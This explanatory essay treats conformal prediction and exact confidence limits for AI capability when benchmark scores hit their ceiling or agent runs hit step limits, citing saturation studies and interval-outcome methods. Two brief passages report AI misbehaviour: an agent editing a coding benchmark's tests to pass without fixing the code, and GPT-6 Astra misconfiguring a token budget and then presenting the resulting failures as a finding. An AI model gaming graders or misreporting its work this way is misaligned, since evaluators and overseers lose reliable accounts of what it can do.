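# Conformal prediction intervals for AI capability when benchmark scores reach their ceiling

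## Top scores, step limits and conformal prediction

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside evaluators use to measure what an AI model can do. A model that answers every item correctly scores 100%, and so would any stronger model. Someone using the score to decide, for instance, whether to release the model would want a range that contains its real capability with a stated probability. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that builds such ranges from the errors of past predictions, and its guarantee requires few assumptions. What interval for the model's capability does a perfect score support?

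A similar difficulty arises with agents, which are AI systems that take many actions in a row to complete a task. Evaluators usually set a step limit, which ends an agent's run after a fixed number of actions, tokens or minutes. If the agent has not finished by then, the evaluator learns only that it needed more than the limit allowed, if it would have finished at all.

### What a cut-off result records

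The ceiling of a benchmark is the highest value it can record, whatever the model could do beyond it. Write c for the ceiling, Y for the underlying capability (the quantity that evaluators want the score to measure) and S for the recorded score. In the simplest case

S = min(Y, c).

A model with capability below the ceiling c gets a score equal to its capability, and every model at or above c gets a score of c. Scores at the ceiling are therefore right-censored, which means we know only that the model's capability is at least c.

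The formula is standard in medical statistics. In *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, Candès, Lei and Ren (2021) write a patient's recorded survival time as min(T, C). In their example, T is the time from hospital admission to death, and C is the time from admission to the day of the analysis. The analyst knows C for every patient but knows T only for those who died before the analysis. For the others, the analyst knows only that T is larger than C. This is called Type I censoring. Agent runs with a step limit have the same form, because the evaluator knows the limit for every run but sees the number of steps to success only for runs that succeeded within it. A run that ends early because the agent submits a wrong answer doesn't fit this form, since the evaluator saw how it ended.

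A censored result is a special case of an interval-valued outcome, an outcome known only to lie between a lower and an upper limit. Household surveys produce many of these. Liu, de Paula and Tamer (2025), in *Prediction Sets and Conformal Inference with Interval Outcomes*, give the example of respondents who will not state their savings but will say that the amount falls between $10,000 and $20,000. The analyst then has a pair of limits, Y^L and Y^U, with the true Y somewhere between them. A benchmark score translates into the same notation:

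- If S is below c, both limits equal S, and the capability is known exactly.
- If S equals c, the lower limit is c and the upper limit is the top of the scale, which is infinity when the scale has no top.

Real scores also contain noise, because a test has finitely many items and a model may answer the same item differently on two attempts. The formula S = min(Y, c) omits this noise to isolate the effect of the cut-off.

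Unlike censoring, which concerns one model's record, saturation concerns a group of models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. A model that scores 98% on such a benchmark has not reached the cut-off, but the gap between it and a model at 99% may be no larger than the noise.

### Three meanings of capability

How much a perfect score leaves open depends on which quantity Y stands for.

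Capability may be a success rate, the share of a large population of tasks that the model would complete, with the benchmark's items as a sample from that population. This scale ends at 100%. If the benchmark's ceiling is also 100%, the interval from the ceiling to the top of the scale is a single point, so the ceiling hides no higher capability. The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling, because the true success rate may be lower than the score. A model that succeeds on 99% of the population will answer 100 independently drawn items without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

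Y may instead be an ability on a scale with no upper limit, such as a chess rating. An accountant and a number theorist would both get full marks on an arithmetic test for ten-year-olds, so the test can't measure the difference in their ability. On such a scale, c is the ability level above which a model answers every item correctly, so a perfect score shows only that Y is somewhere between c and infinity.

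Evaluators often want to know how an agent would do without a step limit. The natural quantity to measure is the time to success, in steps or minutes. If a run is stopped at the limit, its time to success lies between the limit and infinity, where infinity means that the agent would never have succeeded. A long time to success is a sign of weakness, so a step limit hides how slow an agent is and whether more time would have helped it, whereas a benchmark's ceiling hides how good a strong model is. Evaluators who record only success or failure count stopped runs as failures, so their success rate is a lower bound on the rate without a limit.

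### Split conformal prediction

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, credit Vladimir Vovk and co-workers with inventing conformal prediction. Split conformal prediction, the version that requires the least computation, divides the past cases into two groups. With n cases in the second group, it works as follows.

1. Fit a predictor f on the first group. For AI models, the input X might be a model's training compute and its scores on other tests, and f(X) is the predicted capability.
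2. Take the n cases in the second group, the calibration set, and compute the size of the predictor's error on each: R = |Y − f(X)|.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the tolerated share of misses (0.1 for 90% coverage), and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this error q. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
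4. For the new case, report the interval from f(X) − q to f(X) + q.

Conformal prediction works with any predictor that has not seen the calibration cases. A poor predictor makes large errors on the calibration set, so its intervals are wide, but their coverage is still correct. A predictor fits its own training cases too closely, so its errors there are smaller than its errors on new cases. Lei and colleagues warn that intervals based on training errors can therefore fall far short of the target coverage.

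In an invented example, an evaluator has nine calibration models with known success rates, none of them near a ceiling. The predictor missed these rates by 0.8, 1.1, 1.9, 2.4, 3.0, 3.6, 4.2, 5.5 and 7.3 percentage points. For a tenth model, it predicts a success rate of 71%.

| Coverage wanted | k | q (points) | Interval for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 5.5 | 65.5% to 76.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 7.3 | 63.7% to 78.3% |
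| 95% | 10 | infinite | 0% to 100% |

At 95% coverage, the formula uses the tenth smallest error, but there are only nine, so the method returns the whole scale. This interval is valid but useless, because every possible success rate lies inside it. Liu and colleagues note more generally that a set containing every possible value meets any coverage requirement. An informative interval has to rule out values that were possible before the evaluation.

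The calibration set must be large enough that k is no larger than n, which requires n ≥ (1−α)/α. The minimum is therefore 9 cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. At the minimum, q is the largest error in the set, so one badly predicted model determines the width of every interval. Even sets this small can be hard to assemble for frontier AI, where each case may be a separate model whose capability someone has measured well.

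The guarantee is that the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1−α:

P( f(X) − q ≤ Y ≤ f(X) + q ) ≥ 1 − α.

The coverage guarantee holds for any n and any distribution of the data. Lei and colleagues also show that, when no two errors are equal, the coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1), so the intervals are not needlessly wide.

This follows from exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the new case and the calibration cases would not change their joint distribution. If the cases are exchangeable, the new case's error, which is still unknown, is equally likely to have any rank among the n+1 errors (its own and the n calibration errors). The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n+1), and k is chosen to make this at least 1−α. An error among the k smallest is no larger than q, which means that the true value lies inside the interval. In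 the example, the 90% interval fails only if the tenth model is the worst predicted of the ten, which has a one in ten chance of happening.

Exchangeable cases need not be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives an example with two variables that each take the value 0 or 1. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8, and the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. The variables depend on each other, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Models from one laboratory may likewise share traits that make their errors similar without violating exchangeability. A trend over time does violate it, and whether the strongest new model is exchangeable with its predecessors is a separate, serious question.

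Step 2 can use measures other than the absolute error. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version that divides each error by an estimate of how hard the case is to predict, which makes intervals wider for harder cases and narrower for the rest. The guarantee still holds because the argument about ranks works for any measure of misfit that the analyst fixes beforehand.

The theorem guarantees only marginal coverage, the share of all new cases whose true value falls inside the interval. It does not guarantee conditional coverage, which is the same share within a particular group, such as models at the ceiling. If one new model in ten reaches the ceiling, a method can miss the true capability of all of those models, capture it for all the others, and still have 90% marginal coverage. Lei and colleagues note that no method can achieve conditional coverage at every value of the input with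 intervals of finite length unless the analyst adds assumptions about the data. Step 2 also requires a known Y for each calibration case, but a calibration model at the ceiling gives only a lower limit on Y.

### How common saturation is

The calibration cases for a new AI model are mostly earlier models, so it matters how many benchmarks have already stopped telling the leading ones apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level yet observed. Their saturation index compares the spread of the five best scores with the noise to be expected from a finite test:

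R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and index = exp(−R²).

Here s₁ and s₅ are the highest and fifth-highest scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. When the scores are close together relative to the noise, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues class an index of 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level, including 14 that reached 0.9.

| Benchmark | Items | Spread of top five (points) | SE (points) | Index |
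|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 0.22 |

The standard errors look large for tests of this size because Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items as the sample size. This keeps a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the comparison, but it strongly affects the headline figure. The top five scores on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. If all 500 items are counted in the usual way, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points and the index falls from 0.92 to about 0.14, which would put MATH-500 among the benchmarks with low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues ran this comparison across the whole collection, the ranking of benchmarks hardly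 changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence that "nearly half" of them are saturated.

The index also differs from censoring because it uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it registers a tie among the leading models at any score. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its best models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, a plateau that better models may yet break through. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, found the same split when sorting benchmarks by type of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores, while nearly all the writing benchmarks were highly saturated even though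 most had top scores well below the maximum. So on some of the 29 benchmarks, no model has come near the highest recordable score, and S = min(Y, c) with c at 100% is the wrong description of those benchmarks.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the study's joint analysis. Of the benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests had lower indices, partly because more items reduce the standard error, so the same spread of scores gives a lower index. Evaluators can use a longer test to separate models that a shorter one cannot. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

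More benchmarks have saturated since then. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and the full Humanity's Last Exam under "Legacy Evaluations", outside the index it uses to rank current models. Akhtar and colleagues had cited ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle benchmarks meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, as unsaturated despite long exposure. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* showed five entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Their spread is zero, so their saturation index is 1 regardless of the number of items. S = min(Y, c) with a ceiling at 98.5% would produce five identical scores, but the tie alone cannot prove that the ceiling is there.

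On ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, the same listing gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 a score of 100.00%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, adds that this result came with a provider adapter, which is a version of the harness (the software that connects a model to the game). The harness can matter as much as the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar jump for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the same model can score near the ceiling under some conditions and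 far below it under others, Y has to refer to the model together with its harness, and a conformal interval for the adapted system needs calibration errors from runs under comparable conditions.

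## The view that a top score leaves nothing unmeasured

If capability means only the success rate on the benchmark's own kind of task, a perfect score leaves no higher capability unmeasured. Proponents of this view add that capability beyond the test has no numerical value until someone writes a harder test that defines one. They regard a perfect score as an ordinary measurement with sampling error, which evaluators can treat much like a score of 70%.

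Part of the case concerns units. The forum essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes a typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the fraction completed. Its author accepts that such scores can rank models loosely or show that a model has passed a milestone, but rejects them as a measure of how far AI has progressed. An evaluator who extends the scale past 100% must choose units that the benchmark does not contain, and the width of any interval depends on that choice.

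The view also suits conformal prediction. Evaluators can estimate a success rate as precisely as they like by drawing more tasks of the same kind, so they can check the coverage of intervals for it. They have no way to check coverage for a capability that no existing task measures.

For some purposes, it also matters only whether a model reaches the top of the scale. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on work from their employer, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They used Epoch's standards for its staff, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely automate the task. An employer who needs only acceptable work doesn't need to know whether the model could meet a higher standard.

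### Sampling error at a perfect score

The usual error bar doesn't show the uncertainty in a perfect score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the standard error of a score s on n items, √(s(1−s)/n), is zero when s is 100%. The interval then shrinks to a single point, even if the test had only three items.

An exact limit takes two lines to derive. Suppose that the n items are independent draws from the population of tasks and that the model's true success rate is p. The probability of a perfect score is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the value of p at which a perfect score would have had a probability of exactly 5%:

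pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate is below this limit, the model had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. So an evaluator who reports the limit after a perfect score is wrong in at most 5% of tests, whatever the true rate is. For large n, the limit is close to 1 − 3/n.

| Items, all answered correctly | 95% lower limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 81.9% |
| 30 | 90.5% |
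| 100 | 97.0% |
| 198 | 98.5% |
| 500 | 99.4% |

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, so a perfect score would leave a range of 1.5 percentage points. On a 30-question test, the range is more than six times as wide.

The formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider wider than necessary. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For 30 correct answers out of 30, their one-sided lower limits are 91.7% and 90.8%, so the choice of interval matters little. Switching to a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, has a larger effect, lowering the Clopper-Pearson limit to 88.4%.

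A perfect score can be luck. A model with a true success rate of 95% has a 21% chance of answering 30 items without a mistake. If ten such models take the test independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 91%. The 95% confidence limit assumes that the evaluator chose the model before seeing the results, so it is too optimistic for a model chosen because it topped a leaderboard.

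With noise added to the formula S = min(Y, c), a perfect score no longer proves that the capability is at least c. The recorded score can exceed the true success rate, and because the scale ends at 100%, a perfect score always equals or exceeds it.

Related items lower the limit further. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which several questions share a passage of text, and found that intervals that ignore the grouping cover the true rate too rarely. In an extreme case, 30 items might form ten groups of three, with a model always getting all or none of a group right. The test then gives only ten independent results, and the lower limit falls from 90.5% to 74.1%.

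### Errors that a longer test does not remove

A longer test reduces sampling error but not contamination. A model that saw some of the items in training may recall their answers, so those items reveal little about its success on new ones. If a model has memorised half of a 30-item test, only the other 15 items are informative, and the limit for a perfect score is 81.9%. Evaluators rarely know what share of a test a model has memorised. Schmon (2026) argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark supports a claim about capability only after someone has validated it for the particular system, because the same score can support different conclusions for systems with different training histories.

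*Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* (Paul, 2026) reports two models that both scored 100% but differed about 40-fold in sensitivity to paraphrase. Reworded questions are surely the same kind of task, so this is evidence against the view, because models with identical perfect scores can still have different success rates on it. The practical importance depends on the absolute failure rates, since a 40-fold difference could separate 0.1% from 4%, or 0.001% from 0.04%.

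Exploitable graders also inflate scores. If a coding benchmark judges success by running tests that the agent can edit, the agent can pass without fixing the program. Adding more items with the same weakness would make the evaluator more confident in an inflated score. Flawed benchmarks are not rare. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed in its latest reviews, and had too little information to judge four others.

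Wrong answer keys push scores down instead. If a share e of the keys is wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 1 − e, which is the effective ceiling for a model that hasn't seen the keys. Ghosh calls an effective ceiling below 100% a "noise ceiling". In slides for a conference talk, Romano (2023) cited an analysis of ten widely used machine-learning datasets in which 3.4% of the labels were wrong on average. At that rate, a 198-item test would have about seven wrong keys, and a model could get a perfect score only by giving the wrong answer to all seven. A score above the effective ceiling is therefore a warning sign that the model has seen the keys, since that would make it more likely to match the wrong ones.

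This effective ceiling is hard to locate from scores alone. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the best scores over time on each of several benchmarks. The curves level off at 94% for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and at 92% for GPQA Diamond. Errors in the answer keys could explain both figures, but so could a temporary slowdown in progress. The same method gives a plateau of 104% for HumanEval, a programming benchmark with a maximum score of 100%, so a fitted plateau can be wrong by several points.

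### Conformal intervals calibrated on noisy scores

Split conformal prediction requires the true value Y for each calibration case. An evaluator who defines capability as the true success rate usually has only recorded scores S, and the natural shortcut is to compute the errors with S in place of Y. The argument about ranks still works, but only for recorded scores. The resulting interval contains the new model's next recorded score with probability at least 1−α, but there is no longer any guarantee about the true rate.

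Calibrating on noisy values when the aim is to cover the clean ones often does no harm. Noise usually spreads out the recorded values, which makes the calibration errors larger and the intervals wider than necessary. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved this for one common kind of conformal interval. Coverage of the clean value stays at or above the target if the noise is symmetric, single-peaked and independent of the clean value, and the clean values have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution for any given input.

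In one experiment, Einbinder and colleagues predicted how attractive people would find a photograph, on a scale of 1 to 10. They treated the average rating from about 200 people as the truth, but trained and calibrated their models on averages from only ten people. The intervals were wider than those from clean calibration data and covered the 200-person average more often than the 90% target. Much like a ten-person average, a score on a 30-item benchmark is a noisy estimate of the success rate on a whole population of tasks, and its noise is roughly symmetric near the middle of the scale.

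Sampling error can push most scores up or down, but a score of 100% can only equal or exceed the model's true rate. In simulations by Einbinder and colleagues, coverage of the clean values fell below the target when the added noise was always positive, and also when it pulled values towards their average. Training the predictor on clean data removed the shortfall from always-positive noise, but an evaluator who has only recorded scores cannot do this.

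In an invented example, ten models each have a true success rate of 99.9% and take a 30-item test. Nine of them form the calibration set, and the predictor has learned from earlier perfect scores to predict 100% for every model. The nine models answer all 270 of their items correctly with probability 0.999^270 ≈ 0.76. In that case every calibration error is zero, so the 90% interval for the tenth model is the single point 100%, which excludes its true rate. If any of the nine misses an item, the interval extends down to 96.7% or lower and contains the true rate. Over many repetitions, the intervals contain the tenth model's recorded score about 98% of the time but its true rate only 24% of the time. An interval that excludes the true rate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but it implies that a model that fails once in a thousand tasks never fails.

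General corrections for noise help little. Einbinder and colleagues describe one that raises the requested coverage by the total variation distance between the noisy and clean values, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, from 0 to 1. A 30-item test has only 31 possible scores, whereas true rates can vary continuously, so the distance is 1 and the corrected interval covers the whole score scale. More precise methods, such as the one in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* (2024), require the evaluator to know or estimate the noise level. Evaluators can calculate the noise from the random choice of items, since the variance of a score is p(1−p)/n, but they seldom know how much noise comes from contamination or wrong answer keys.

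### Scores on harder tests and real work

A high score on a benchmark that measures only its own kind of task may not carry over to the next benchmark. Paul reports that scores fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, to 77.8% on its successor, SWE-bench Pro, although the models kept their ranking. Scores fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. Paul distinguishes ranking methods, which requires only that the test gives consistent results, from making a claim about capability, which requires evidence that success extends beyond the test. Rankings also held when Paul used 264,761 paraphrased questions, with rank correlations above 0.9 among models of the same cohort.

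The fall to 0.37% is less informative than it looks because the two ARC benchmarks use different scales. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-3 was the first major change of format in the series, from static puzzles to interactive environments that require exploration, memory and planning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the newer benchmark compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline, so an agent that completes a level very inefficiently can score close to zero on that level. GPT-6 Astra also came close to the maximum score later, with the provider adapter.

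The view also doesn't hold for ARC-AGI-3, whose total score is capped at 100% even though a single level can earn up to 115% for play that is more efficient than the human baseline. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that the model beat that baseline on 96% of levels. The capped total cannot show how far ahead of the baseline a model is overall, although the benchmark's own units can measure action efficiency past the cap.

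A fairer comparison is between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which both consist of static puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) covers seven systems that were tested on both. Each scored lower on the second, losing between 23% and 77% of its original score. People also did worse on the second test, with average individual accuracy falling from 76% to 60%, a relative drop of 21%. Greater difficulty could explain most of the smallest drop among the systems, but not the largest ones.

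Epoch's test used real work instead of a new benchmark. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if an employee had made it, so Hong and colleagues stress that the models did not complete 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) tested newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

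OpenAI reported that the same GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A near-perfect score on very difficult problems therefore did not imply acceptable results on office work. This evidence comes from a few tasks at a single organisation. Hong and colleagues had also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing a task that models can do keeps the test informative, but it also lowers the average score.

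A defender of the view can accept all of these results, since a success rate on mathematics problems does not measure skill at graphic design. But the score then measures something much narrower than most of its readers have in mind.

### Why safety decisions need more

People who make safety decisions usually need to know about tasks harder than those in the test. OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and described its results there and on ARC-AGI-3 as the limit of what these evaluations can measure. Someone deciding whether to release such a model already knows that it can do the benchmark's hacking tasks, but not whether it could break into better-defended systems. An interval from 98.5% to 100% for the success rate on the easier tasks does not help answer that question.

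Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* draws a related distinction between benchmarks that guide development and benchmarks that certify a product. A developer who misreads a score during development may lose a training cycle but can recover. When a score serves as a certificate, a mistake harms other people. The view that a top score leaves nothing unmeasured suits development, where a team that reaches 100% can move on to a harder test, but a release decision often cannot wait for a harder test.

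The view also treats an unmeasured capability as nonexistent. Before ARC Prize published ARC-AGI-3, existing models already had some level of ability at its games, and publication only let people measure it. Likewise, a model either can or cannot break into a particular network, whether or not anyone has built a benchmark for it. The argument about units is right that the benchmark supplies no single number for "capability beyond the test", but success on harder tasks is still defined, because each harder population of tasks has its own success rate.

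A test can miss rare failures even when it contains the right kind of task. Suppose a model refuses all 198 dangerous requests in a safety test. The exact limit still allows a failure rate of up to 1.5%, or about 15,000 failures in a million similar requests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 independent requests with no failures.

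## The view that a top score supports only a lower bound

When capability means ability on a scale with no upper limit, a perfect score shows that the model's ability is at or above the ceiling c. Proponents of this view hold that the score shows nothing more, so they report the lower limit and leave the upper end of the interval open.

Liu and colleagues supply the statistical theory for this position. They developed it for survey answers like the savings ranges described earlier, and they assume nothing about where in the range the true amount lies. They also allow the choice to give a range to depend on the amount, since people with unusually high incomes, for example, may prefer to be vague.

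Their approach belongs to partial identification, a branch of econometrics that grew out of Charles Manski's work. A quantity is partially identified when unlimited data would still leave a range of possible answers. Researchers in this field report the whole range, because a single answer that depends on an untestable assumption is less credible. For an average, the range runs from the average of the recorded lower limits to the average of the upper limits. If the capability scale has no upper bound and even one model in a thousand is at the benchmark's ceiling, the average of the upper limits is infinite. The median is more robust, since its upper limit is finite as long as fewer than half of the models are at the ceiling. Conformal limits, like the median, are based on ranks, so they can also stay finite if the share of models at the ceiling is small enough.

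### Coverage under every compatible distribution

When some outcomes are intervals, many distributions of the true values fit the recorded data equally well. Liu and colleagues call a prediction set C valid only if its coverage is high enough under all of them:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution P compatible with the recorded data.

Suppose a large population of models takes a test with its ceiling at an ability of 150. Of these models, 25% have measured abilities below 100, 60% have measured abilities between 100 and 150, and 15% are at the ceiling. If all the models at the ceiling have abilities between 150 and 200, the interval from 100 to 200 covers 75% of the population. If they all have abilities above 200, it covers 60%. The recorded data fit both possibilities, so an evaluator can guarantee only 60% coverage.

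In Lemma 2.3, Liu and colleagues prove that this worst case has a simple formula:

lowest compatible value of P(Y ∈ C) = P([Y^L, Y^U] ⊆ C).

The right-hand side is the probability that the set contains the whole recorded interval. Analysts can estimate it because they observe both limits, even though they never observe Y. In the example, the interval from 100 to 200 contains the measured abilities of 60% of the models. It doesn't contain the recorded interval of any ceiling model, because that interval runs from 150 to infinity.

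Coverage can't be lower than the right-hand side, because the true value lies inside the recorded interval, so a set that contains the whole interval must contain the true value. Coverage can be that low if, whenever part of a recorded interval lies outside the set, the true value is in that part. The resulting distribution fits all the recorded data, and under it the set contains the true value only when it contains the whole interval. The proof also works for intervals that run to infinity, since it needs only one point outside the set.

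The lemma shows that anyone who makes no assumption about the hidden values must require the set to contain whole intervals. As a result, actual coverage may be well above the target if the hidden values lie close to their lower limits.

### The conformal procedure

The lemma concerns a population whose distribution is known. To get a guarantee from a finite sample, Liu and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction to recorded intervals. They divide the cases and choose q, the k-th smallest calibration error, as in the ordinary version, but change the other steps:

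1. On the training set, estimate for each input x the shortest interval, from t₀(x) to t₁(x), that contains the whole recorded interval with probability 1 − α.
2. For each calibration case, compute the error s = max{t₀(x) − Y^L, Y^U − t₁(x)}.
3. For a new case, report the interval from t₀(x) − q to t₁(x) + q.

The error s is the distance by which both ends of the fitted interval must move outwards to contain the recorded interval. Suppose the fitted interval for a household's savings is $20,000 to $50,000. A household that reports $45,000 to $60,000 has an error of $10,000. One that reports $25,000 to $40,000 has an error of −$5,000, because both ends could move inwards by that amount and still contain the reported interval. If most errors are negative, q may be negative too, and the last step then shrinks a fitted interval that was wider than necessary.

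Their Theorem 4.1 guarantees that the reported interval contains the new case's true value with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution. They state it for independent cases from one distribution but note that exchangeability is enough for the conformal step. The proof applies the usual rank argument to s. With probability at least 1 − α, the new case's error is at most q, so the reported interval contains the whole recorded interval and therefore the true value. The procedure needs only the recorded limits of each calibration case, not its true value.

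### Simulations, wages and incomes

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated designs, each with 2,500 cases and a 90% target, and repeated each experiment 100 times. Every outcome was an interval in one design, while in the other two, 20% of outcomes were known only to within an interval one unit wide. On average, the prediction sets contained the whole recorded interval close to 90% of the time in all three designs, and they were smaller than those from two methods based on quantile regression. These conditions are milder than a benchmark ceiling, because the intervals in the last two designs were narrow and the calibration sets had about 625 cases.

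The first application used UK job adverts posted in early 2022. Of 7,742 adverts for IT jobs that mentioned pay, 64% gave a range. The 90% interval for annual pay ran from £22,961 to £187,842 in London and from £21,053 to £136,800 in Glasgow. Most of this width came from real differences between jobs, because the pay ranges in individual adverts were typically narrow. Partial identification adds little width when the recorded intervals are short.

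The second application more closely resembles a score ceiling. In the 2023 US Current Population Survey, people who would not state their income could choose from a few brackets, and the highest was "over $60,000". This bracket has no upper end, so Liu and colleagues set one at $400,000. They compared their intervals with conformal intervals computed after imputation, in which the survey fills in an exact income from a similar person in the same bracket. The table gives the upper ends of the 90% intervals for people with about 20 years of work experience, and the share of new respondents whose whole recorded bracket lay inside the interval.

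| Years of education | Upper end, brackets kept | Upper end, incomes imputed | Brackets covered, brackets kept | Brackets covered, incomes imputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $487,130 | $138,579 | 90.6% | 85.1% |
| 14 | $437,834 | $160,643 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| 16 | $437,338 | $272,613 | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| 18 | $431,918 | $309,918 | 90.8% | 80.4% |

The upper end rises with education when incomes are imputed, as one would expect, but hardly varies when brackets are kept. Before the conformal adjustment, the upper ends for the four groups were all between $397,250 and $401,500, almost exactly the cap that Liu and colleagues had chosen. The upper end therefore reflects their assumption much more than what people earn. Without the cap, any interval that contained one of these top brackets would be infinite.

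### How many ceiling cases an upper limit can tolerate

To isolate the effect of a ceiling, Liu and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in the paper's appendix, in which they simulated outcomes between −5 and 5 and recorded every value of 1.4 or more as "1.4 to 5". About 22% of outcomes fell into this top bracket, so a valid interval with a 90% target has to contain the bracket and extend up to 5. The standard procedure moves both ends by the same amount, so raising the upper end by 3.6 also lowered the other end by 3.6. The intervals averaged 9.24 units on a 10-unit scale and covered 99.99% of outcomes. A second version used the known reporting rule to move the ends separately. Its intervals averaged 5.64 units and covered 94.8% of outcomes. They ran from about −0.64 to 5, so they excluded low values but no high ones.

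On an unbounded scale, the bracket for a top score runs from 1.4 to infinity. The standard procedure then returns the whole scale, so an evaluator facing a benchmark ceiling should compute the two limits separately, which preserves the lower one.

For the upper limit, let f(X) be the predicted ability of a model and define the error of each calibration case as

e = Y^U − f(X).

Let q be the k-th smallest of the n errors, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The upper limit for a new model is f(X) + q. A calibration model at the ceiling has Y^U = ∞, so its error is infinite. If m of the n models are at the ceiling, there are n − m finite errors, and these come first when the evaluator sorts them. The k-th smallest error is finite only if k ≤ n − m, which gives the counting rule:

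m ≤ n − ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

With 99 calibration models and α = 0.10, k is 90. Suppose nine of the models are at the ceiling. The other 90 have finite errors, and q is the largest of these. If that error is 14 points and the new model has a predicted ability of 140, the upper limit is 154. If ten models were at the ceiling, only 89 errors would be finite, so q would be infinite and the interval would have no upper limit.

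| Calibration cases | Ceiling cases allowed at 80% coverage | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | no finite limit |
| 19 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 99 | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| 199 | 39 | 19 | 9 |

A two-sided 90% interval with a 5% chance of error at each end requires the 95% column for its upper end. Even a finite upper limit guarantees only marginal coverage, so it may miss every model at the ceiling.

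A better predictor cannot change the number of infinite errors. If f predicted the ability of all 99 models perfectly, the measured models would have errors of zero, but each ceiling model's error would still be infinity minus a finite number, which is infinity. The evaluator cannot credit the predictor for being right about the ceiling models because the recorded data cannot confirm it.

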